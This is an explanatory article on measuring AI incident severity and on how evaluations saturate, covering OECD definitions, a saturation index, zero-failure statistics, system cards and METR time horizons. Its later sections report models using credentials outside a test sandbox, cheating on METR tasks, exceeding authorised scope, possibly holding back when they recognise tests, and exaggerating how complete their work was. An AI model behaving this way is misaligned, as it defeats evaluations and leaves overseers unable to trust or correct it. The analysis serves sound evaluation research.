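# Measuring the severity of AI incidents when evaluations saturate or miss new kinds of failure

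## What is the severity of an AI incident, and what can tests say about it in advance?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm. Its severity is how bad that harm was or could have been. Developers, regulators and operators of public incident databases rate severity, for example to decide which event to investigate first or which ones a company must report to the authorities. AI companies also test their models before release, partly to learn how much damage the models could do, and companies and governments rely on the results when deciding whether a release should go ahead. Rating severity and predicting it are both getting harder now that models are too capable for existing tests to measure and fail in ways nobody planned for.

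### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written after a survey of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition covers harm to mental health, harm from misuse, and incidents that a developer causes before release, for instance by training a model on proprietary material in breach of copyright.

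An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. They rank serious incidents and disasters above ordinary incidents. A serious incident might be a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, while a disaster disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Risk engineers instead use "hazard" to mean the source of a risk, such as a dangerous ability in a model, whether or not any event has taken place.

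Laws and databases differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident, so the same event can appear in one record and be missing from another. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events in which an AI system nearly caused harm. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, mostly requires harm too, but it makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk.

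Even a single definition leaves the line between incidents and hazards unclear. The OECD's monitor finds incidents in news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model labels every article about an event, and the event takes the most common label. An event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if the model labels two of its three articles as hazards.

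### Severity, likelihood and risk

*AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for rating AI risks, defines *severity* as the magnitude or intensity of the negative impacts of an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unintended consequences. *Likelihood* is how probable the harm is. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard on product safety, defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. In an example from Perset and Aranda, moving a chemical plant into a densely populated area doesn't make an explosion more probable, but it raises the risk because the consequences would be worse.

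A severity level combines several aspects of harm into one grade. The frameworks in the OECD survey also sort harm by who suffers it, how far it spreads geographically, whether it is reversible, whether it recurs and how long it lasts. Only some of this is easy to count. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, separate tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as psychological distress or loss of trust. In one of their cases, which involves both, the Dutch Tax Authority used a risk prediction system that wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Households fell into debt, which can be added up in euros. The system also accused immigrant families disproportionately, a harm with no obvious monetary value. Hoffmann and Frase note that reasonable people often disagree about whether an intangible harm has occurred at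 all, so ratings of its severity are less reliable.

### Realised and potential severity

In a hypothetical case, a clinic asks an AI agent, a system that acts through other software with little supervision, to remove duplicate entries from its appointment records. The agent deletes all the records. A technician restores the previous night's backup within an hour, and the receptionist calls two patients to rebook.

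The realised severity, or how bad the actual harm was, is low, because the harm amounted to an hour's work and two phone calls. The potential severity is how bad the harm could plausibly have been if the event had continued. Without the backup, the clinic would have lost months of bookings and some patients would have missed treatment. Realised severity is the right measure for counting how much harm AI systems have done, but it is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, because the agent had nothing to do with the backup.

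To rate potential severity, a rater must decide how far to trace the possible consequences. One rater might stop at a week of chaos in the waiting room, while another goes on to a cancer patient whose follow-up scan disappears. Because the definition includes the word "plausibly", raters must also judge likelihood, although the measure was supposed to cover magnitude alone. Two careful raters can therefore agree on every fact of the case and still differ by a level or more.

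The OECD's reporting form mixes the two kinds of severity. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the options for severity as hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. If the list is read as a ranking, a near miss that might have killed a hundred people ranks below an incident that wasted an afternoon of one person's time. A separate, optional field records quantities such as deaths, injuries and economic losses.

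A ranking of this sort is an *ordinal scale*, which orders the levels without measuring the distance between them. A serious incident is worse than an incident, but the labels don't show whether it is twice or fifty times as bad. Perset and Aranda accept that smaller incidents may accumulate into a serious one, but the scale doesn't specify how many smaller incidents equal a serious one.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for how they set the levels. It is often unclear whether each step up in level represents a similar increase in harm.

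### Can it do harm, and does it?

An *evaluation* is a systematic assessment of an AI system's performance, abilities, weaknesses or effects. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a standard way of scoring them. The important distinction is between tests of capability and tests of behaviour, which the field calls *propensity*. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do.

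*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates the difference between capability and propensity with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A model may be able to calculate these averages and still choose the 1% chance of $500. That failure comes from its tendency to take risks, and no test of arithmetic would reveal it. Propensities also have to be scored differently from capabilities, where more is better. Each task has a lower and an upper bound, and a model fails if it is too cautious or too reckless for the task.

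A capability test would have been nearly useless to the clinic, because any agent with write access to a database can delete its contents. The clinic needed to know whether this agent would do so when someone asked it to tidy up.

Neither kind of test gives a firm upper limit on how severe an incident could be. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a capability score is a lower bound, because success on a task proves that the model can do it, whereas failure may only mean that the testers did not get the best out of the model. Its example is the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2. In the first tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.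 An estimate of potential severity based on the first result would have been far too low.

Tests of behaviour can likewise show that a model behaves badly but never that it doesn't. Evaluators sometimes put a model in a situation where it could apparently do harm unobserved. If it does no harm, it may have recognised the test, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. The report also describes a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals.

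### From a test score to a forecast of harm

Suppose a score is accurate. It is still a long way from a statement about harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model and criticise the common practice of treating them as its output. At least four things lie between a model and the harm it does:

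- **Capability**: whether the system can take the harmful step and, for accidents, how often it does so.
- **Access**: who can use the system, and what tools and permissions it has.
- **Safeguards**: what stands in the way, from filters and human approval to backups.
- **Exposure**: how many people, records or machines are within reach, and how often.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the risk from a chain of this kind, mainly for cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that all the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage from each success.

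The clinic's accident fits the same pattern, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 clinics each use the agent for 100 record-keeping tasks a year, or 20,000 in total. In testing, the agent tries to wipe the records once in 10,000 tasks, so we would expect two attempts a year. Half the clinics have given it permission to delete, so on average one attempt a year could go through. A confirmation prompt stops nine in ten of these, which leaves 0.1 wipes a year. One clinic in five has no working backup, so the forecast is 0.02 permanent losses a year, or one every 50 years.

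The evaluation supplied only one figure in that calculation, the rate of one attempt in 10,000 tasks. It would also have covered access if the testers had given the agent the permissions that clinics actually grant. The other figures, such as the number of clinics using the agent, have to come from elsewhere. If the agent spreads to 20,000 clinics, the forecast rises to two permanent losses a year, but the test score does not change. Even the attempt rate is hard to measure, because a test of 500 tasks would have had about a 95% chance of showing no attempts.

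The multiplication also assumes that the factors are independent, and Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates tend to overlook dependencies between them. Clinics where staff click through warnings may well be the ones that never set up a backup. If every attempt that gets past the prompt happens at a clinic with no backup, permanent losses come to 0.1 a year, five times the first forecast, even though the separate figures have not changed.

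Exposure is probably the link testers most often leave out. Safety benchmarks commonly report how often a model refuses harmful requests and treat every category of harm as equally common. In real use, their frequencies differ by orders of magnitude, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out, so similar refusal rates can correspond to very different amounts of harm.

Murray and colleagues want to be able to make statements such as "if a model scores above a given mark, we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion." They acknowledge that data on harm traceable to AI are scarce, so they fill many of the gaps with structured estimates from experts. They also do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

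### Three ways the measurement fails

So far we have assumed that the test can still detect differences and that the severity scale has a category for the event, but sometimes neither is true.

*The test reaches its ceiling.* Bengio and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when many models score near the top, so that it no longer separates them well. The score is still a lower bound on a model's capability, but an uninformative one. In a forecast like the clinic's, the capability figure would stop changing even as the models kept improving, and so the forecast would stop changing too.

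The OECD's severity scale has no level above disaster, so an event that overwhelms one town receives the same label as an event that overwhelms a continent. A harder test would not fix this, because the problem lies in how events are rated after they happen.

*The failure fits no test or category.* This is a coverage gap. Evaluators test for the dangers they have thought of, and Barnett and Thiergart expect AI systems to develop abilities that those evaluators had considered implausible. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss. Coverage gaps are harder to notice than a ceiling, because evaluators can take scores of 98% and 99% as a warning, but a failure that nobody tests for produces no score.

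Rating schemes usually handle new kinds of harm with a residual category. Hoffmann and Frase include an "Other" category because new types of harm continue to emerge, and the OECD's form has one as well. This keeps the event on record, but the scheme doesn't describe what the levels mean for that kind of harm. The category can also grow to hold most incidents. Sidhu and colleagues remark that this would now happen with a classification by technology that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Constantly revising the categories would prevent this, but incidents from before and after each change would no longer be comparable.

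## How can one tell that an evaluation has stopped measuring?

An evaluation stops measuring when a better model would no longer get a noticeably better score. One can check for this by comparing the gap between the best models' scores with the random error in those scores. A high score alone doesn't prove that an evaluation has reached this point. On a test with 20,000 items, a model that scores 97% is almost certainly better at those items than one that scores 96%, but on a test with 50 items, the same gap amounts to half a question, which is too small to distinguish from random error.

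### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a number between 0 and 1, using only the published scores of the five best models and the number of items in the test.

The calculation starts with the *standard error*, which estimates how much a score would typically change if the model took a similar test with new items. For a score s, written as a fraction, on a test with n items, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with an "effective" number, m = n^0.5, so a test with 400 items counts as one with 20. Benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the full n would make the standard errors of the largest so small that they would seldom look saturated.

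They then combine the errors of the first and fifth models into the standard error of the gap between them:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

Dividing the gap by this error gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the index is S = exp(−R²). If the five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. S falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low if S is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high above that.

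Suppose a test has 400 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%. With 20 effective items, the two terms under the root are 0.95 × 0.05/20 = 0.0024 and 0.92 × 0.08/20 = 0.0037, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.078, or 7.8 percentage points. The actual gap is 3 points. R is therefore 0.39 and S is 0.86, which is "high". The result changes completely if all 400 items count in full:

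| Exponent applied to n | Effective items | Error of the gap | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34.8 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 (the default) | 20 | 7.8 points | 0.39 | 0.86 | high |
| 1 | 400 | 1.7 points | 1.72 | 0.05 | low |

The exponent of 0.5, which counts 400 answers as 20, does not come from statistical theory. Akhtar and colleagues defend it as a compromise between ignoring the size of the test and letting it dominate. When they tried other exponents, the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.88 for an exponent of 0 and 0.92 for an exponent of 1. The labels changed much more, with only 23% of benchmarks keeping theirs at an exponent of 0 and 18% at an exponent of 1. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48% with the same label. Most of the changes were to a neighbouring label,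 but it is safer to use the index for comparing benchmarks than for declaring any one of them saturated.

Even a test with a "low" saturation label may not reliably separate the models. By the usual statistical convention, two scores differ reliably only if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and a gap of exactly that size gives S = 0.02. In the last row of the table, R is 1.72, so the test cannot reliably separate the first model from the fifth even with every item counted, yet its saturation is labelled "low". The formula can also overstate saturation, because it treats the models as if each had taken a separate test. They all answer the same items, and an item-by-item comparison can often detect smaller differences.

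### Which benchmarks wear out

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which they found in developers' reports or among highly cited papers. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. The total of 29 depends on the default exponent, because counting every item in full would lower the index of every benchmark.

The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 43% among those released in the past two years to 55% among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed many features together. The other was the number of items, partly because of how the index is calculated, since a larger test has a smaller error and therefore a lower index. Developers tuning their models against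 the same benchmark for years would explain the effect of age, but the data cannot show that this is the cause.

Keeping the test items secret did not seem to help prevent saturation, but the comparison included only four private benchmarks against 56 public ones, too few to rule out a benefit. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Expert-curated benchmarks held up better than others of similar age, and several, such as BIG-Bench Hard, remain unsaturated after long use.

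Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in governance often can't keep up with how quickly benchmarks go stale. They consider the worst case to be saturation on a test that was flawed from the start, because it creates false confidence that the question is settled.

### Stagnation below the ceiling

If five models all score between 30% and 31% on a test of 400 items, the index is 0.995, even though none of them has mastered the test. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation*, meaning that the top models are statistically alike but have not reached the ceiling. In saturation proper, they are also near the ceiling. The index cannot distinguish the two because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling.

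The difference matters for forecasting because a stagnant test may start working again when someone finds a better way to build models. Akhtar and Reuel's example is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Scores clustered well below the ceiling until newer designs raised them, and by February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 94%.

It is often hard to tell where an evaluation's ceiling is. In February 2026, the five models that Anthropic compared on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, scored between 76.2% and 80.9%, which gives an index of 0.86 on 500 problems. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often fail have faulty checks that reject correct solutions, so part of the gap between these scores and 100% does not reflect the models' ability. ExploitGym, a test of the ability to exploit software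 flaws, has the same problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's newest model solved 341 of the test's 869 tasks and that some of the others have no solution.

### When a perfect score is zero failures

Many safety tests count failures, so the best possible score is zero. Once a model reaches zero, its score can't improve even if the model keeps getting safer, and a zero is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

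Let p be the probability that a model fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, because any larger p would make a run with no failures even less likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, so p is approximately 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model that has no failures in 1,000 trials could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

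If the clinic's record-keeping agent made no attempts in a test of 500 tasks, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.6%, 60 times the true rate of one attempt in 10,000 tasks. A cautious forecaster would then have to allow for 120 attempts a year when the true figure is two. Lowering the bound to the true rate would take 30,000 tasks without an attempt. The 500-task test also could not distinguish this agent from one a hundred times safer, since both would most likely score zero.

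The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent. But testers often run a few scenarios many times each. If 1,000 trials come from 50 scenarios run 20 times each, and each scenario either always sets off the failure or never does, then there are only 50 independent trials and the bound is 6%.

OpenAI has reported a zero of this kind on a test it built of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the scope its user authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and its successor GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is plainly a large improvement, but how precisely we know its size depends on the number of cases. Zero in 100 cases would be compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to 0.3%.

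The calculation also breaks down if the model recognises the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could not be solved inside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 and its sister version Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

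Test awareness could distort capability scores as well. In November, thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's high-level biology tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. His best explanation is that the model recognized it was being tested and held back. This is a guess, and the two sets of tests may measure different skills. Still, a flat line on a chart of scores has at least three possible causes: the models stopped improving, the test saturated, or the newest model held back.

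### What developers report about their own tests

AI companies publish a *system card* with most major releases, describing what the model can do and how they tested its safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the model "has saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" and that Anthropic can no longer use them to track progress. In its own testing, Anthropic had also seen skills that these benchmarks did not capture, including some it had expected only from later models.

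That statement was based on scores of about 100% on the Cybench benchmark and 66% on CyberGym. On Cybench, the model had 30 attempts at each task and needed only one success to pass. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would pass a task 96% of the time, so this scoring rule makes a near-perfect score much easier to reach. The CyberGym score counts only first attempts, and the model left about a third of the tasks unsolved. Anthropic evidently uses "saturated" more loosely than Akhtar and colleagues do.

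Anthropic faced a harder decision over AI research. Its threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It had used automated tasks to show that its models fell short, but Opus 4.6 scored at roughly the level above which those tasks could no longer rule out that ability. Anthropic then relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful supporting software.

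The survey was a crude measure. *Special edition* (lifearchitect, 2026) quotes a passage from the card in which estimates of the model's effect on productivity run from 30% to 700%. Anthropic called this kind of assessment difficult and subjective. To avoid depending on it, the company also wrote a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

By September 2026 Anthropic had stopped running the automated research tasks because recent models had passed the best human scores on many of them, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic relied instead on its staff's daily use of the model and measures of how fast its research was moving. One such measure is an index that combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tasks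 on a common scale. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

The same card describes a simulated influence campaign in which a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and the people the model was trying to influence were simulated.

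OpenAI has reached a different kind of ceiling, the top of the scale it uses to judge test results. The highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it grades dangerous abilities, is Critical. In cybersecurity, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same grade two months later. The grade cannot show whether the newer model is more dangerous, and thezvi suggests adding another level.

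### Time horizons and the trouble with long tasks

A *time horizon* measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, so in principle it has no top score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives a model software tasks that range, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, from a few minutes to a whole day of human work. There are more than 100 of them, and METR records how often the model completes each one. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time t that a human expert needs:

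chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since the chance is exactly one half when t equals h. With β = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The hours refer to human working time, not to how long the model runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

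This works well while a model fails at some of the longer tasks. METR put the horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 75 minutes to just under six hours. But if a model succeeds at nearly everything, the curve doesn't fall to 50% anywhere among the tasks, and the horizon becomes an extrapolation from a few of the hardest ones. Each judgement about those few tasks has a large effect on the result.

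In June 2026 METR (2026) published what happened when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. Cheating here means exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibits. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
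|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

Each way of scoring cheating has a plausible defence and a serious flaw. Counting it as failure is right if the aim is to measure how much honest work the model does, but it may understate what the model could do if it had to solve the tasks properly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so some of the spread may come from the test itself.

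METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That inference is reasonable, but it depends partly on figures from the company under evaluation. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post because the work involved confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

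Because Sol cheated so openly, and because OpenAI detected and disclosed incidents within the company, METR thought that any worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. By that reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's 0% could mean that the model misbehaves less or that it avoids detection better, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

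### Solved, dangerous or unknown

Akhtar and colleagues accept that a saturated test means models have mastered the task if the test is sound and measures a clearly defined skill. But tests are often unsound, and they found documented problems, such as wrong answers or test items that had leaked into training data, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. Anthropic suspected a leak when Opus 4.6 scored 99.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

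When tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, a cautious developer can assume that the model has it, as Anthropic does with biological weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology exercises where Anthropic had set 0.80 as a mark of notable ability, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions where experts average 0.22. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes its first threshold for such weapons, which concerns help for people with only basic technical training, but it applies the corresponding safeguards anyway. Filters broad enough to be safe also block harmless requests. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing and said that protection was as strong as before.

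The remaining option is to treat the result as uninformative, as Anthropic did with the influence campaign. This goes too far for a capability test, because the score is still a lower bound, even if it doesn't show whether success in the test would carry over to real targets. So a saturated capability test can support a decision to add safeguards, but showing that the model falls short of a danger threshold above the test's ceiling requires other evidence.

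Critics doubt that the other evidence is good enough. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi wrote of the February card that readers could no longer learn much from the formal tests and that the system for assigning safety levels had broken down, although he agreed with the decision to release the model. In July, he complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests of autonomy were fully saturated, that Anthropic was judging by "vibes", and that he saw no sign of a remedy. By November he was asking what score on the 5.2 models' biology and cybersecurity tests would have changed Anthropic's mind. This is a fair question for any developer, because a test plays no part in a decision if no possible result would have changed it.

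Anthropic's case rests on more than impressions. In September it listed specific ways in which Mythos 5.1 fell short of its researchers, such as stating guesses as facts and exaggerating how complete its work was. But the company's threshold for automated research has a second condition, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet this one either. thezvi objects that a METR report from a few days earlier had put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned a newer internal model, which he considers reasonably close in ability. He also cites an estimate of 1.88 with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so the true value could be above 2. The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to state that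 it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

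## Which tests can take over when an evaluation reaches its ceiling?

When a model reaches the ceiling of an evaluation, evaluators need an *overflow test*, a second test that measures results beyond the range of the first. Harder tasks can serve this purpose, but models can soon reach the ceiling on those too. Trials with human volunteers, staff surveys and companies' internal records have no top score in the same sense, but they are less precise or harder for outsiders to check.

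### Why a full score gives only a lower bound

*Item response theory*, the method behind Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, comes from exam design. Its simplest form is:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The model has a 50% chance of passing if the two are equal, and a 95% chance if its ability is three units above the difficulty.

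Suppose a model passes three tasks, of difficulty 1, 2 and 3. If its ability were 4, it would pass them with probabilities 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73, and pass all three with probability 0.61. At an ability of 6, the probability of passing all three is 0.93, and it keeps rising towards 1 as ability increases. A full score is unlikely at low abilities, so it sets a lower bound on the model's ability, but it gives no best estimate because a higher ability always fits the score slightly better.

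One harder task that the model fails changes this. The last column of the table adds a failure on a task of difficulty 6:

| Ability θ | Probability of passing all three tasks | Probability of passing all three and failing the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 4.8 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.02 |

The last column peaks at an ability of about 4.8, which becomes the estimate. This estimate is finite, but its standard error is about 1.6, so a 95% interval would run from 1.6 to 8. It also depends heavily on the one failure. If the failed task had a difficulty of 8, the estimate would be 5.7. For a precise estimate, evaluators need many tasks close to the model's level, including some it passes and some it fails.

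### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons use the same formula, with a task's difficulty set to the steepness of the curve times the logarithm of the time a human expert needs. The horizon is the model's ability converted into hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that new benchmarks replace saturated ones every year or two and their scores are not comparable, whereas a human can be timed on any task. METR could therefore put GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as models that write complex programs.

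To extend the chart upwards, METR has to find tasks that take people longer. In January 2026 METR released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 73 new tasks:

| | Original set | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks on which METR timed people | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon (95% interval) | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
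| Doubling time of the horizon since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The new tasks made the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 much tighter. They also lowered the horizon of one GPT-4 version by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the trend since 2023 looked about 20% faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Extending a test this way therefore slightly changes what it measures, and some of the apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks.

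The extra range lasted a few weeks. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributes the width to the benchmark being nearly saturated. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could set an upper limit on the estimate. He quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February also described the set as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates in June, from 11 to more than 270 hours, were mostly beyond that limit.

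Raising the longest tasks from 8 hours to 64 hours, or three doublings, would keep the test useful for only about nine more months if the horizon on the new set keeps doubling about every 89 days, as it has since 2024. Having three people complete each of 30 such tasks would take 5,760 hours of skilled work. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR has paid, that would cost roughly $290,000 to $580,000 before bonuses. METR could instead estimate how long a person would take, as it did for 26 of its 31 long tasks, but the scale would then rest on guesses in the range where the newest models fall.

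METR extended its tests again on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models still have plenty of room to improve on these open-ended tasks, but no program can check the answers, so the scores depend on the judgement of a few people. The models may therefore look weaker partly because the graders prefer their own methods.

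### Objections to the time horizon

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace skilled workers.

The tasks are unrealistic. A program scores all of them, they involve no other agents, and few penalize a single mistake. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", and in its original 2025 paper no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

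Models may have seen some of the answers. Most of the tasks that determined the original chart came from a collection called HCAST, and about a third of HCAST had public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the task families that METR used. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

The human times are not very reliable. METR based them on 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, and recruited people mainly through its employees' professional network. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin says rewards slow work, but it also offered bonuses for speed.

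METR accepts much of the complaint about realism. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours, not what an employee who knows the project could do. It says that the human times probably overstate how long an expert would need, that agents do worse on messier work, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. METR defends self-contained tasks as fairer to both people and models. Its contractors averaged about five years of relevant experience, and it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. These answers don't address the leaked solutions.

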